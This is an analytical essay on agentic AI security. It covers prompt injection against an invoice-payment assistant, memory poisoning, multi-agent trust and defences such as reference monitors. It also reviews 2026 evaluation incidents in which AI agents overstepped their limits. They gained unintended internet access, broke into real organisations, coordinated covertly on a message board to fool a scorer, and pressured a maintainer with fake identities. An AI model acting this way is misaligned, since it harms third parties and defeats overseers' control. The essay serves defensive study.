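In A, the attack produces a reply that confirms the wrong account. Nothing happens until the clerk sends the reply or changes the supplier's record, and he can see that the number in the draft does not match the one on the page. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on attacks, notes that many failures of a standalone language model end at its output unless a person or another component acts on it.

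In B, the payment code is that other component. It pays the attacker immediately, and the first person to notice may be the supplier, who asks weeks later where the money is. B contains no agent, so a company that reviewed only its agents would miss the point where a bad output first causes a loss.

In A and D, the clerk can catch the attack before the company loses any money, if he actually checks. In the other four configurations, people can only discover the attack afterwards, and the company gets the money back only if the bank can recall it.

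### Borrowed authority

The attacker in this example can only send an email. The bank would refuse a payment order from a stranger, but C has the company's credentials and can be tricked into using them, which makes it a confused deputy.

C also gives the attacker more options than B. The hidden text could tell the model to look up another supplier's prices and email them to the attacker. C has permission to look up orders and write to suppliers, and neither action would seem odd by itself. Baek and colleagues list this among the threats to agents, because individually permitted operations can add up to something the rules were meant to prevent.

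Joint guidance on agentic AI from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describes a similar case. In its hypothetical scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments through the agent. The logs look legitimate because every action carries the agent's trusted identity. Someone reading C's logs would have the same difficulty, because the logs would show the company's own assistant paying a supplier.

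Criminals were tricking clerks with false bank details long before language models existed, but *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) argues that companies have surrounded human employees with safeguards that software agents lack. A clerk who approves a payment is responsible for it and can say that he is unsure. Nobody is responsible for an agent's approval unless the company has assigned that responsibility. Outsiders can also influence an agent more easily, because they only need to affect something it reads. Dykstra does not claim that people are safe delegates. His argument is weaker for D, where a person is still responsible for the payment, than for C.

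Splitting up the work does not necessarily keep authority away from the attacker. In F, the false account number can reach the payer through the checker. Removing the reader's permissions would not prevent this, because the reader already has no access to the bank.

### What persistence does to the numbers

When C finishes processing the malicious invoice, the attacker loses control of the model, although the emails it sent and the payments it made remain. In E, the model can save the attacker's account number in its notes. The supplier's next genuine invoice would contain nothing suspicious, but the money could still go to the attacker.

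*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a similar attack on a real product. A vulnerability in the ChatGPT app for macOS let a malicious document or website add instructions to the app's long-term memory. After one successful attack, the app sent all the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

Stored instructions can also take effect later. Google's guide to agent risks, *Focus on Agents*, gives the example of a calendar invitation with a hidden instruction to open the front door when the user later says an unrelated word. Someone investigating why the door opened would have little reason to check the calendar.

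The effect of persistence is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose E handles one invoice a night for 100 nights, every invoice contains an attack, and each attack has a 1% chance of success. If every run started fresh, the expected number of affected runs would be

100 × 0.01 = 1

If the first success contaminates its own run and all later ones, run k is affected whenever at least one of the first k attacks has succeeded. The chance of that is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, so the expected number of affected runs is

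Σₖ₌₁¹⁰⁰ (1 − 0.99ᵏ) ≈ 37.2

The chance that at least one attack succeeds is about 63% for both systems. A security test that checked only whether any attack succeeded would therefore rate them as equally safe, although one would suffer 37 times as much damage.

The 1% rate is only an illustration. GPT-6 Astra's result in OpenAI's prompt-injection tests implies an attack success rate of 0.21%. The table gives the expected number of affected runs at both rates, and adds a version of E in which the harness deletes all notes after every ten runs.

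| What happens to the notes | Attacks succeed 1% of the time | Attacks succeed 0.21% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| There are none, and every run starts fresh | 1 | 0.2 |
| The harness deletes them after every ten runs | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| They last for all 100 runs | 37 | 10 |

Deleting the notes regularly reduces the damage more than switching to a model that is almost five times as resistant. But it also makes the notes much less useful, because the company wants the assistant to remember a supplier's habits for longer than ten days.

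These figures depend on several assumptions:

- Each attack has the same chance of success, whatever happened before.
- A success always produces a bad note.
- The harness supplies that note in every later run, and it always causes a bad payment.
- Nobody finds the note.

Most of these assumptions are pessimistic. A note about one supplier would affect only that supplier's invoices, and most companies are not attacked every night. If only one of the 100 invoices is malicious and it arrives on a random night, the expected number of affected runs is 0.01 without notes and about 0.5 with them. Both numbers are much lower, but persistence still increases the expected number of affected runs about 50 times. The assumption of independence may be too optimistic, because a real attacker can learn from failed attempts.

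An attack can also spread between agents. Baek and colleagues describe how a compromised agent can write to a shared memory and so influence agents that never encountered the attacker. If the company's purchasing assistant also read E's notes, it could place new orders with the false details, and the calculation for E alone would not include that damage.

### What researchers have tested

Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies from 2022 to 2026 and sorted the threats into 32 families. They describe each family by four things:

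T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩

S is the surface, the part of the system that the attack affects, such as planning, memory or tools. B is the boundary through which the attack enters or spreads, for example between an agent and its environment or between two agents. P is the security property that the attack violates, and A is the kind of architecture in which researchers have tried the attack. The malicious invoice has three quite different descriptions under this scheme.

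| Attack | Surface | Boundary | Property violated | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C pays the attacker | Reasoning and planning; action and tools | Agent and environment | Integrity of goals and of authorised actions | Single agent |
| E saves a false note | Memory and knowledge | Agent and environment | Integrity of stored knowledge | Single agent, as the nearest fit |
| F's checker misleads the payer | Reasoning and planning | Agent and agent | Integrity of trust between parties | Hierarchy under an orchestrator |

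The table shows why one test of resistance to prompt injection is not enough for all three. Examining only the text entering the system would show the cause each time, but not whether a note survives overnight or whether the payer questions the checker.

The scheme deliberately leaves out the order of events. This is a serious omission for E, where an invoice on Monday changes a payment on Tuesday. A company's own description would also need to include how long each piece of information lasts and who reads it next.

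Baek and colleagues looked more closely at 22 studies that carried out attacks and published code, data or other materials. Sixteen tested single agents and six tested several agents together. Most of the attacks were prompt injections, jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions), poisoned memories or attacks through tools. Human oversight and attacks that last from one session to the next received less attention. Only seven of the 22 studies tested a defence. Baek and colleagues stress that these gaps concern the studies they selected, since other researchers may have done such work without publishing their materials.

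The experiments closest to C, E and F measure different things. AgentDojo (2024) has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases in simulated email, banking, travel and office software. It places the attacker's instructions in data that a tool returns and tests whether the agent carries them out. It also measures whether the agent still does what the user wanted, which matters because an assistant that rejected every invoice would resist every attack hidden in one.

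AgentLAB (2026) has 644 attack cases in 28 environments. In its memory tests, researchers plant a malicious memory in one phase, then check whether the agent retrieves and uses it in a later scenario. Without the second phase, the tests would show only that an agent can store bad information. This two-phase setup resembles what happens between two nights in E.

In two experiments on communication between agents, the result depended on the attacker's aim. In AiTM (2025), the attacker intercepts messages in a group of agents to steer their answers to multiple-choice questions. In MAMA (2026), one agent in a group of four to six holds fictional personal details, and another tries to extract them. Chains of agents were especially vulnerable to AiTM's tampering, but were generally among the arrangements that leaked least in MAMA. These results do not conflict, because the attacker had different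 powers in each experiment. A company that arranged F's agents in a chain might protect its suppliers' data and still make it easier for a false message to reach the payer.

Success rates from such experiments are hard to compare because "success" can mean anything from producing a forbidden sentence to changing a bank balance. Baek and colleagues propose three levels: the attack changes the model's response; it changes the agent's goal, state, plan or chosen action; or it has a harmful effect that a tester can verify. If D's model requests a payment to the attacker and the clerk refuses, the attack reaches the second level but not the third. B doesn't fit this scale well because it contains no agent, yet a changed response can move money immediately.

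### The OWASP lists and the agencies' five classes

Many companies start from a published list of risks. OWASP, a non-profit community best known for its rankings of web security flaws, has separate lists for language-model applications and agentic ones. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduce the agentic list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by saying that generative AI had developed within a year from chatbots into agents that plan, act and coordinate. OWASP (2026) released its latest list for language-model applications in August.

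The table gives the language-model risks as listed in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* and the agentic risks as listed by Giskard (2025), a company that sells AI testing.

| Rank | Language-model applications | Agentic applications |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse and exploitation |
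| 3 | Excessive agency | Identity and privilege abuse |
| 4 | Supply chain risks | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Unexpected code execution |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Memory and context poisoning |
| 7 | Misinformation | Insecure communication between agents |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Cascading failures |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Exploitation of trust between people and agents |
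| 10 | Improper output handling | Rogue agents |

TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises goal hijack as malicious content changing an agent's objectives or decisions. The hidden text does this to C, so the first entry on each list describes the same attack at different points. The lists have also become more similar. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026 What's New* says the prompt-injection entry now covers both attacks that persist in memory and the damage an injected agent can do. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third.

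A company that chose a list by its title could easily underrate or miss its system's main risk. B is not an agent, so the company would use the language-model list, where improper output handling comes last. But that is B's main weakness, because its code accepts an account number from the model without checking it. E is not an agent in the usual sense either, but its worst risk, memory poisoning, has its own entry only on the agentic list.

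The rankings are also weaker evidence than they look. Invicti reports that OWASP still bases its language-model list on a community vote, although it also analysed a collection of real incidents for the first time. The votes and the incident data sometimes pointed to different risks. Prompt injection came first despite few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Attacks may be rarer than practitioners fear, but some may also go unrecognised, since a company that paid the wrong account because of a prompt injection might record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud.

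The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners do not rank risks. They sort them into five classes, each with a scenario:

- Privilege: an agent has more access than it needs, like the procurement agent.
- Design and configuration: a customer-support agent checks permissions once at start-up and keeps relying on the old answer after an attacker has compromised one of its components.
- Behaviour: an agent that installs software updates also deletes the firewall logs, because an insider without the right privileges added that to a request.
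- Structure: agents overload one another with repeated tasks, accept false outputs and then spread instructions from a malicious tool.
- Accountability: several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and nobody can determine which one caused it.

These classes overlap. The update agent could delete the logs only because the organisation had given it write access to most of the file system, so its "behaviour" risk was also a privilege risk. For the invoice assistant, the classes are most useful as a set of questions. The question about accountability is easy to forget when a company moves from C to F.

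### Limits on dangerous combinations

Some defences remove something the attack needs instead of trying to detect it. In June 2025, Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to three properties that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An attacker who controls the content can get a system with all three to send out the private data. C has all three, because it can look up orders, read strangers' invoices and write emails. Removing any one of the three properties blocks this kind of theft.

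Meta's "Rule of Two", from October 2025, extends the idea beyond data theft. In one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should work under supervision, such as a person's approval. C breaks this rule. D formally satisfies it, although people often approve dangerous requests.

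The invoice assistant shows why the extension was necessary. If C could no longer look up orders and had no other private data, it would not have the lethal trifecta, but a malicious invoice could still make it pay the attacker, because stealing money does not require the model to reveal private data.

Both rules also depend on what a company counts as one system. B's model reads untrusted invoices but has no access to the bank, so it seems to comply with the Rule of Two on its own. But B as a whole has all three properties, because the payment code supplies the other two. Similarly, F's reader handles the untrusted text and its payer handles the money, so each agent could pass if checked separately, even though the whole system fails. The rule works for F only if the messages between the agents can't carry the attacker's influence, or if the company counts those messages as untrusted input.

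E has the same problem across sessions, because Meta's rule applies to each session separately. Even if Tuesday's session involves only invoices from suppliers the company trusts, Monday's notes may derive from a stranger's invoice, so a defender has to count them as untrustworthy input too.

### Checks outside the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, by researchers from several universities and companies including Google and NVIDIA, goes further. It recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats an ordinary program, and enforcing the important rules elsewhere. The central mechanism is a reference monitor, a small piece of trusted software that permits or refuses each action according to a written policy. For C, it could work like this:

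1. The model requests a payment of €800 to a certain account.
2. Before the harness runs the tool, the monitor looks up the supplier's verified account and the matching order.
3. If the account or the amount doesn't match, the monitor refuses the payment, whatever reason the model gave.

This check works whether the wrong account came from hidden text, a forged invoice or the model's own mistake. It does not depend on how well the model recognises attacks, so the company can replace the model without losing the protection. As long as the rules keep the same meaning and the monitor works correctly, tightening the policy cannot allow an action it already blocked. A new model offers no such guarantee, because it may resist some attacks better and others worse.

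The monitor must check every relevant action, a requirement that security engineers call complete mediation. In E, the relevant actions include writing to the notes. The company could stop the model from recording account numbers, or it could have the payment code take them only from verified records. The second option would still let the model record that a supplier sends its invoices late or uses an odd format.

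The paper supports its case with eleven attacks on real agents. It classifies all eleven as involving information going somewhere it should not have gone, and more than half as also involving excessive privileges. These examples were chosen to illustrate the paper's principles, so the proportions are weak evidence about attacks in general. In one attack, hidden text in a code file made Claude Code read secret keys and send them out through a network command that Anthropic had mistakenly exempted from approval. This case shows how a single exemption can undo an approval system that covers many other commands.

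Using a second language model as the monitor does not meet the paper's standard, because an attacker may be able to fool that model too. The automated classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is one such monitor. It can still prevent many bad actions, and the paper accepts such defences as an addition to fixed rules.

Another mechanism, information flow control, labels data by its source and tracks the labels through the system. An account number from a stranger's invoice would be labeled "untrusted", and the monitor would block payments to it until someone confirmed the number with the supplier. Language models make this difficult because they mix everything in their input. Once C has read an untrusted invoice, the monitor has to treat everything C writes as untrusted, including its summary of the company's own records. The paper calls this "label explosion" and describes it as unsolved. David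 C's rule for lowering a model's privileges has a similar drawback.

Fixed policies also have limits. The company has no verified account to compare when an invoice comes from a new supplier. Somebody has to add each new supplier, and a sensible attacker would target that step. A policy can also be wrong or incomplete, and the paper offers no reliable way to turn an instruction such as "do not share sensitive data" into exact rules.

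The paper also discusses the objection that a capable enough agent will find a way around any monitor. It answers that containment was incomplete in the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents used a shared service that the restrictions did not fully cover. That is a fair diagnosis of one incident, but it also suggests that complete mediation is hard to achieve even for a company with strong reasons to try.

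### Authority or agentic behaviour

A sceptic could still argue that the word "agentic" adds nothing, because the danger comes from what a system has the authority to do. Suppose the company removes C's email and payment tools, leaving it able only to look up orders. C still plans, chooses its own steps and works in a loop, but the malicious invoice can now do little more than make it give a wrong answer. B can pay the attacker even though it does none of those things.

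NVIDIA attributes most of the risk to an agent's tools. In its guide, Google considers the severity of an unintended action directly proportional to the agent's capabilities, and says excessive permissions make it worse. But Google also links severity to autonomy there, because an agent that can do more by itself is more dangerous when someone manipulates it.

The sceptic's argument leaves out that systems with the same authority can have very different expected losses. B and E use identical payment code. If that code limits each payment to €1,000 and every affected run loses the full amount, then with 100 attacks and a 1% success rate, B's expected loss is €1,000 and E's is about €37,000. To reduce E's expected loss to B's by restricting its authority alone, the company would have to limit each payment to about €27, and the assistant could then pay hardly any invoices.

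B makes one payment for each invoice, so a limit of €1,000 per payment is also a limit per invoice. C works in a loop and can call its payment tool repeatedly, so the hidden text could ask for twenty payments of €900. Each would be within the limit, but together they would cost €18,000. The company therefore needs to limit C's total payments per invoice or per day.

The sceptic's best reply is to broaden the definition of authority to include permission to write notes that the model will read later and permission to send messages that the payer will believe. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lends some support to this by including updates to persistent state among the actions that a monitor should control. On this definition, E has more authority than B, and authority explains the whole difference between them.

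That reply is reasonable, but it changes what a defender has to look for. B and E would have identical lists of credentials and permissions, so the defender still has to investigate what the system stores, who reads it later and how many actions one input can cause. The sceptic is right to start with permissions, because the rest of the analysis can wait if a system can't change anything important or disclose anything private. Once it can do either, its behaviour determines how often and for how long an attacker can use that authority.

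OWASP's agentic list reflects both concerns. Security engineers have long applied least privilege, which gives each component only the access it needs. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* reports that OWASP has added "least agency", which gives an agent only as much autonomy as a safe, limited task requires. Replacing C with D reduces agency but leaves privilege unchanged, while removing C's payment tool reduces privilege.

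### Existing frameworks or new ones

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to handle agentic AI within their existing security frameworks, because AI systems are still IT systems. Least privilege, separation between components, monitoring and incident response plans all apply to the invoice assistant. The agencies also recommend using agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out C, since few companies would consider unsupervised payments low-risk.

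*Securing Agentic AI* (Narajala and Narayan, 2025) argues that existing frameworks are not enough because they often treat a language model as an isolated component or offer only high-level advice. It identifies nine threats to agents in five areas, one of which is persistence over time. Seven security and AI specialists reviewed the analysis, but it is mostly theoretical and was not tested extensively on live systems. OWASP has since filled part of the gap with its agentic list and the broader entry on prompt injection.

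Their own method also weakens the case for starting again. They map each of their threats to STRIDE, an established scheme that covers spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The false note in E fits easily under tampering, so an existing framework can cover the threat as long as the analyst knows that the notes are worth protecting.

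The agencies partly concede this. They say that current frameworks may miss some attacks unique to agents, and that analysing components one at a time is insufficient because many risks come from how the parts interact. Their advice is sound for controls, which a company mostly has already, but less helpful for deciding what those controls should cover. A conventional inventory of E would include the bank credentials and the supplier database, but it might well omit a text file of remarks about suppliers, even though one sentence in that file could redirect the next payment.

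## Whether the incidents of 2026 arose in the model, the agent or the system

In July 2026, agents under test in OpenAI's research environment could leave messages for one another in a repository that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart but overlooked this channel. About 700 of these agents later attacked Hugging Face. In the same month, Anthropic and the UK's AISI found that agents in their own tests had also acted against real targets.

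All three cases come from cybersecurity evaluations, in which a tester asks an agent to break into a practice target. The agent usually has to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded.

### Three tests that reached real targets

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but some obtained it. They found other people's login details exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and describe what they learned in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents posted over 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. Roughly 95% of the agents in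 the attack ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. Claude did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company. In four runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model couldn't reach its fictional target and broke into a real organisation's application instead.

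AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

### How much came from the models

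AISI's runs come closest to a comparison between models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions, spread over 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs.

Fisher's exact test, which assumes independent runs, puts the chance of a gap this large at about 2% if the two models were equally prone to this behaviour. These runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that made the task seem impossible without going out of scope, so the gap could be partly due to one model receiving more of those prompts.

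Anthropic's three models also behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the target was real, but carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real, then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the system date was 2026. The research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic warns against treating these cases as a controlled comparison, since each model had a different task and saw different evidence.

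For the Hugging Face attack, the best evidence about the model comes from its training. OpenAI reviewed old training records and found that the research model had sometimes earned a reward by using infrastructure in ways nobody intended. This became more common during one training run. The rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly constant, but the more serious kinds, such as sharing data, increased sharply.

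Agents seem to have kept the habit of creating message boards after losing the old messages. OpenAI replaced the repository on 6 July, which erased an earlier board, and by 8 July agents had created new ones using a different method. OpenAI notes that the research model had trained while agents were using the earlier board. Because the old messages were gone, the model's weights are the most plausible link between the old and new boards, although agents with the same tools and problem could also have come up with the idea independently.

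The 95% figure is weaker evidence about the model than it seems. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on several models, and nobody can calculate how prone each model was to join the attack without knowing how many agents used that model.

The harness also made a large difference. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model compromises out-of-scope infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the production harness and system prompt could cut that rate to less than 1% of the rate with the simpler prompts used in research. OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments, but even a much smaller effect would mean that the model's propensity to do this depends on the software around it.

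A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) quotes AISI's prompt as including the instruction "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work". If the quotation is accurate, some of the persistence that AISI describes may have come from AISI's own instructions.

### Access and impossible tasks

The three organisations made different mistakes about what their agents could reach. AISI granted internet access for downloads but did not anticipate that agents would use it to contact people. Anthropic told its agents in the prompt that they had no internet access, but the network provided it. OpenAI's agents started with little authority and gained more by exploiting weaknesses and using exposed credentials. A list of their permissions on 7 July would have shown access to a package repository but to nothing belonging to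 Hugging Face.

Many ExploitGym tasks are also impossible. Its developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one. This does not prove that impossibility alone drove agents there. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to use the board, and a task without a solution gives an agent more time to look for other routes.

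AISI likewise suspects that near-impossible tasks encourage models to break limits. However, some of its agents went out of scope even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

### What the agents were looking for

Wijk and colleagues disagree that the agents carried out the attack to get the answers to their test. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it, and they could have submitted it for full marks. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents wanted the answers, and OpenAI's technical report still says that they tried to cheat by finding solutions online.

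The agents did not do so, because they had read the paper about ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would also check how they got the flag. OpenAI had not implemented any such check, but hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer they expected. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work, because the agents hoped that records of other test runs stored there would show how the scorer worked.

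This account fits the evidence better, because an agent that already has the flag and thinks its task is impossible has little use for a solution. Some agents may still have wanted answers, and OpenAI reports that agents asked on 8 July for public material about the tests. "Motive" here means the purpose agents stated in their written reasoning, which can leave out things that affected their actions. But if Wijk and colleagues are right, protecting the answers would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

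The false belief about the scorer also spread through the board. A new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder but a larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and told it that the scorer was strict, and the new agent then organised hundreds of others around that problem. This is a real example of the failure in configuration F, where the payer relies on a mistaken verdict from the checker.

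### What the message board added

Once one agent had found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, participation in the attack rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90%. A simple calculation shows why sharing matters so much. Suppose each of 700 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way in. If they work alone, the expected number with access is

700 × 0.001 = 0.7

If the first to succeed tells all the others, the expected number is

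700 × (1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰) ≈ 353

As with E's saved notes, the chance of at least one success is the same in both cases, here about 50%.

The board also made new kinds of work possible. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. An agent working alone has no reason to run such an experiment, since nobody would be left to use the results. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

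The evidence does not support attributing everything to coordination. Nobody ran the same agents without a board for comparison. Wijk and colleagues found it hard to tell how much coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. During the period they studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer. OpenAI reports that two agents independently got out of their sandboxes on 9 July, and Anthropic's models breached three organisations without any reported cooperation. A breach does not require coordination, although coordination greatly increased the scale of this one.

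OpenAI thinks the agents' improvised communication generalised from training with an official tool for working with other agents. Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, but joined partly because they were inclined to help their "peers". A tester could measure that inclination in a single agent by planting a message from an imaginary colleague and seeing whether the agent agrees to help. This would give some warning that 700 agents might try to act together, but it would not reveal what they could do.

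### Which change would have prevented each incident

| | Attack on Hugging Face | Anthropic's breaches | AISI's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Training had rewarded some out-of-scope behaviour | Two of three models continued despite signs that the target was real | Mythos 5 accounted for 9 of the 10 runs |
| Tools and authority | Little at first; agents acquired more | Internet access that the prompt denied | Internet access by design |
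| Configuration | Impossible tasks, a shared repository, reduced safeguards | An open connection and no limits on where to search | Some faulty prompts and no live monitoring of the test |
| Interaction | Agents shared discoveries and divided up the work | None reported | Later agents reused accounts left by an earlier one |
| Most promising single change | Remove the shared repository | Close the connection | Limit internet access to approved download sites |

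Removing the repository would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the repository was both the agents' main message board and their main route to the internet. OpenAI has since removed it from that research environment. Better prompts and a production harness would also have helped. But a hundredfold reduction applied equally to the 700 attackers would still leave seven, which might be too many because one agent's discovery can be enough to start an attack.

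Anthropic thinks that closing the connection would have stopped all six runs, and that Claude probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. Using a different model would have been less reliable, because even the model that eventually stopped had first broken into a real system.

The model matters most in AISI's case. Without Mythos 5, only one of the 10 runs would remain, but limiting the agents to approved sites would probably have prevented that one as well.

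The three most promising changes are all to the system, but this doesn't mean the models were blameless. A model that always stayed within its scope would also have prevented every case, but it is much easier to verify that a connection is closed than that a model will behave well. Anthropic concludes that its incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". That is fair for the runs in which Claude thought its target was simulated, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that the company was real.

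People could also have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signals. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the repository. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing two days later. The leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time how significant the communication between agents was.

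### Which account would have given a warning

A defender who defined agentic AI as several agents working together would have found none in OpenAI's design, because each agent was supposed to work alone. The board then gave 1,200 agents

1,200 × 1,199 = 1,438,800

one-way channels that the design did not include. The plural view would have helped only if the defender had also asked which shared services agents could turn into channels. It would have given no warning of Anthropic's breaches.

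The behavioural view classifies all these agents as agentic, along with those in the more than 140,000 Anthropic runs that caused no incident, so the label alone can't warn a defender of an incident. The test behind it is still useful. A defender who looked for anything one agent could write and another could later read would have had to examine the repository. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material there from earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. AISI's later agents also reused another agent's accounts. The defender would have to treat all the runs as one system, because an agent in one run acted on state from another.

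The view that the behavior was trained in would have been most useful to OpenAI, whose training records already contained the warning signs. It would also have given AISI a reason to test each model on an impossible task before opening the internet connection. But Anthropic could not have learned from Claude's weights that its network was misconfigured.

All three tests had high autonomy on the OECD's scale because nobody approved individual actions. This is normal for such tests, so the grade would not have distinguished these three from others. The wider deployment view would have covered more of what went wrong, including the open connection, the lack of live monitoring and the decisions of OpenAI's staff, but only if someone had checked the actual network instead of relying on the prompt or the design documents.

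### How reliable the evidence is

Three cases are too few to show how often each kind of failure occurs, and the number of known cases depends on how hard the organisations look. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January.

The organisations also largely investigated themselves. METR's inquiry is the main exception, but OpenAI set the dates it covered and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. They couldn't run the research model. To read the transcripts, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and they warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing.

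Their inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent root-cause investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour. The evidence on whether training contributed to the Hugging Face attack comes from OpenAI, so the claim that it did has less independent support than the account of how the agents worked together.

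The tests also differed from ordinary use because the agents' task was to attack something and the testers had switched off safeguards that customers' systems normally have. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar behaviour outside testing. Configuration C is not instructed to break into anything, but it could also face a task it cannot complete, such as an invoice that matches no order. The company can test how it responds to such a task before connecting it to real payments.
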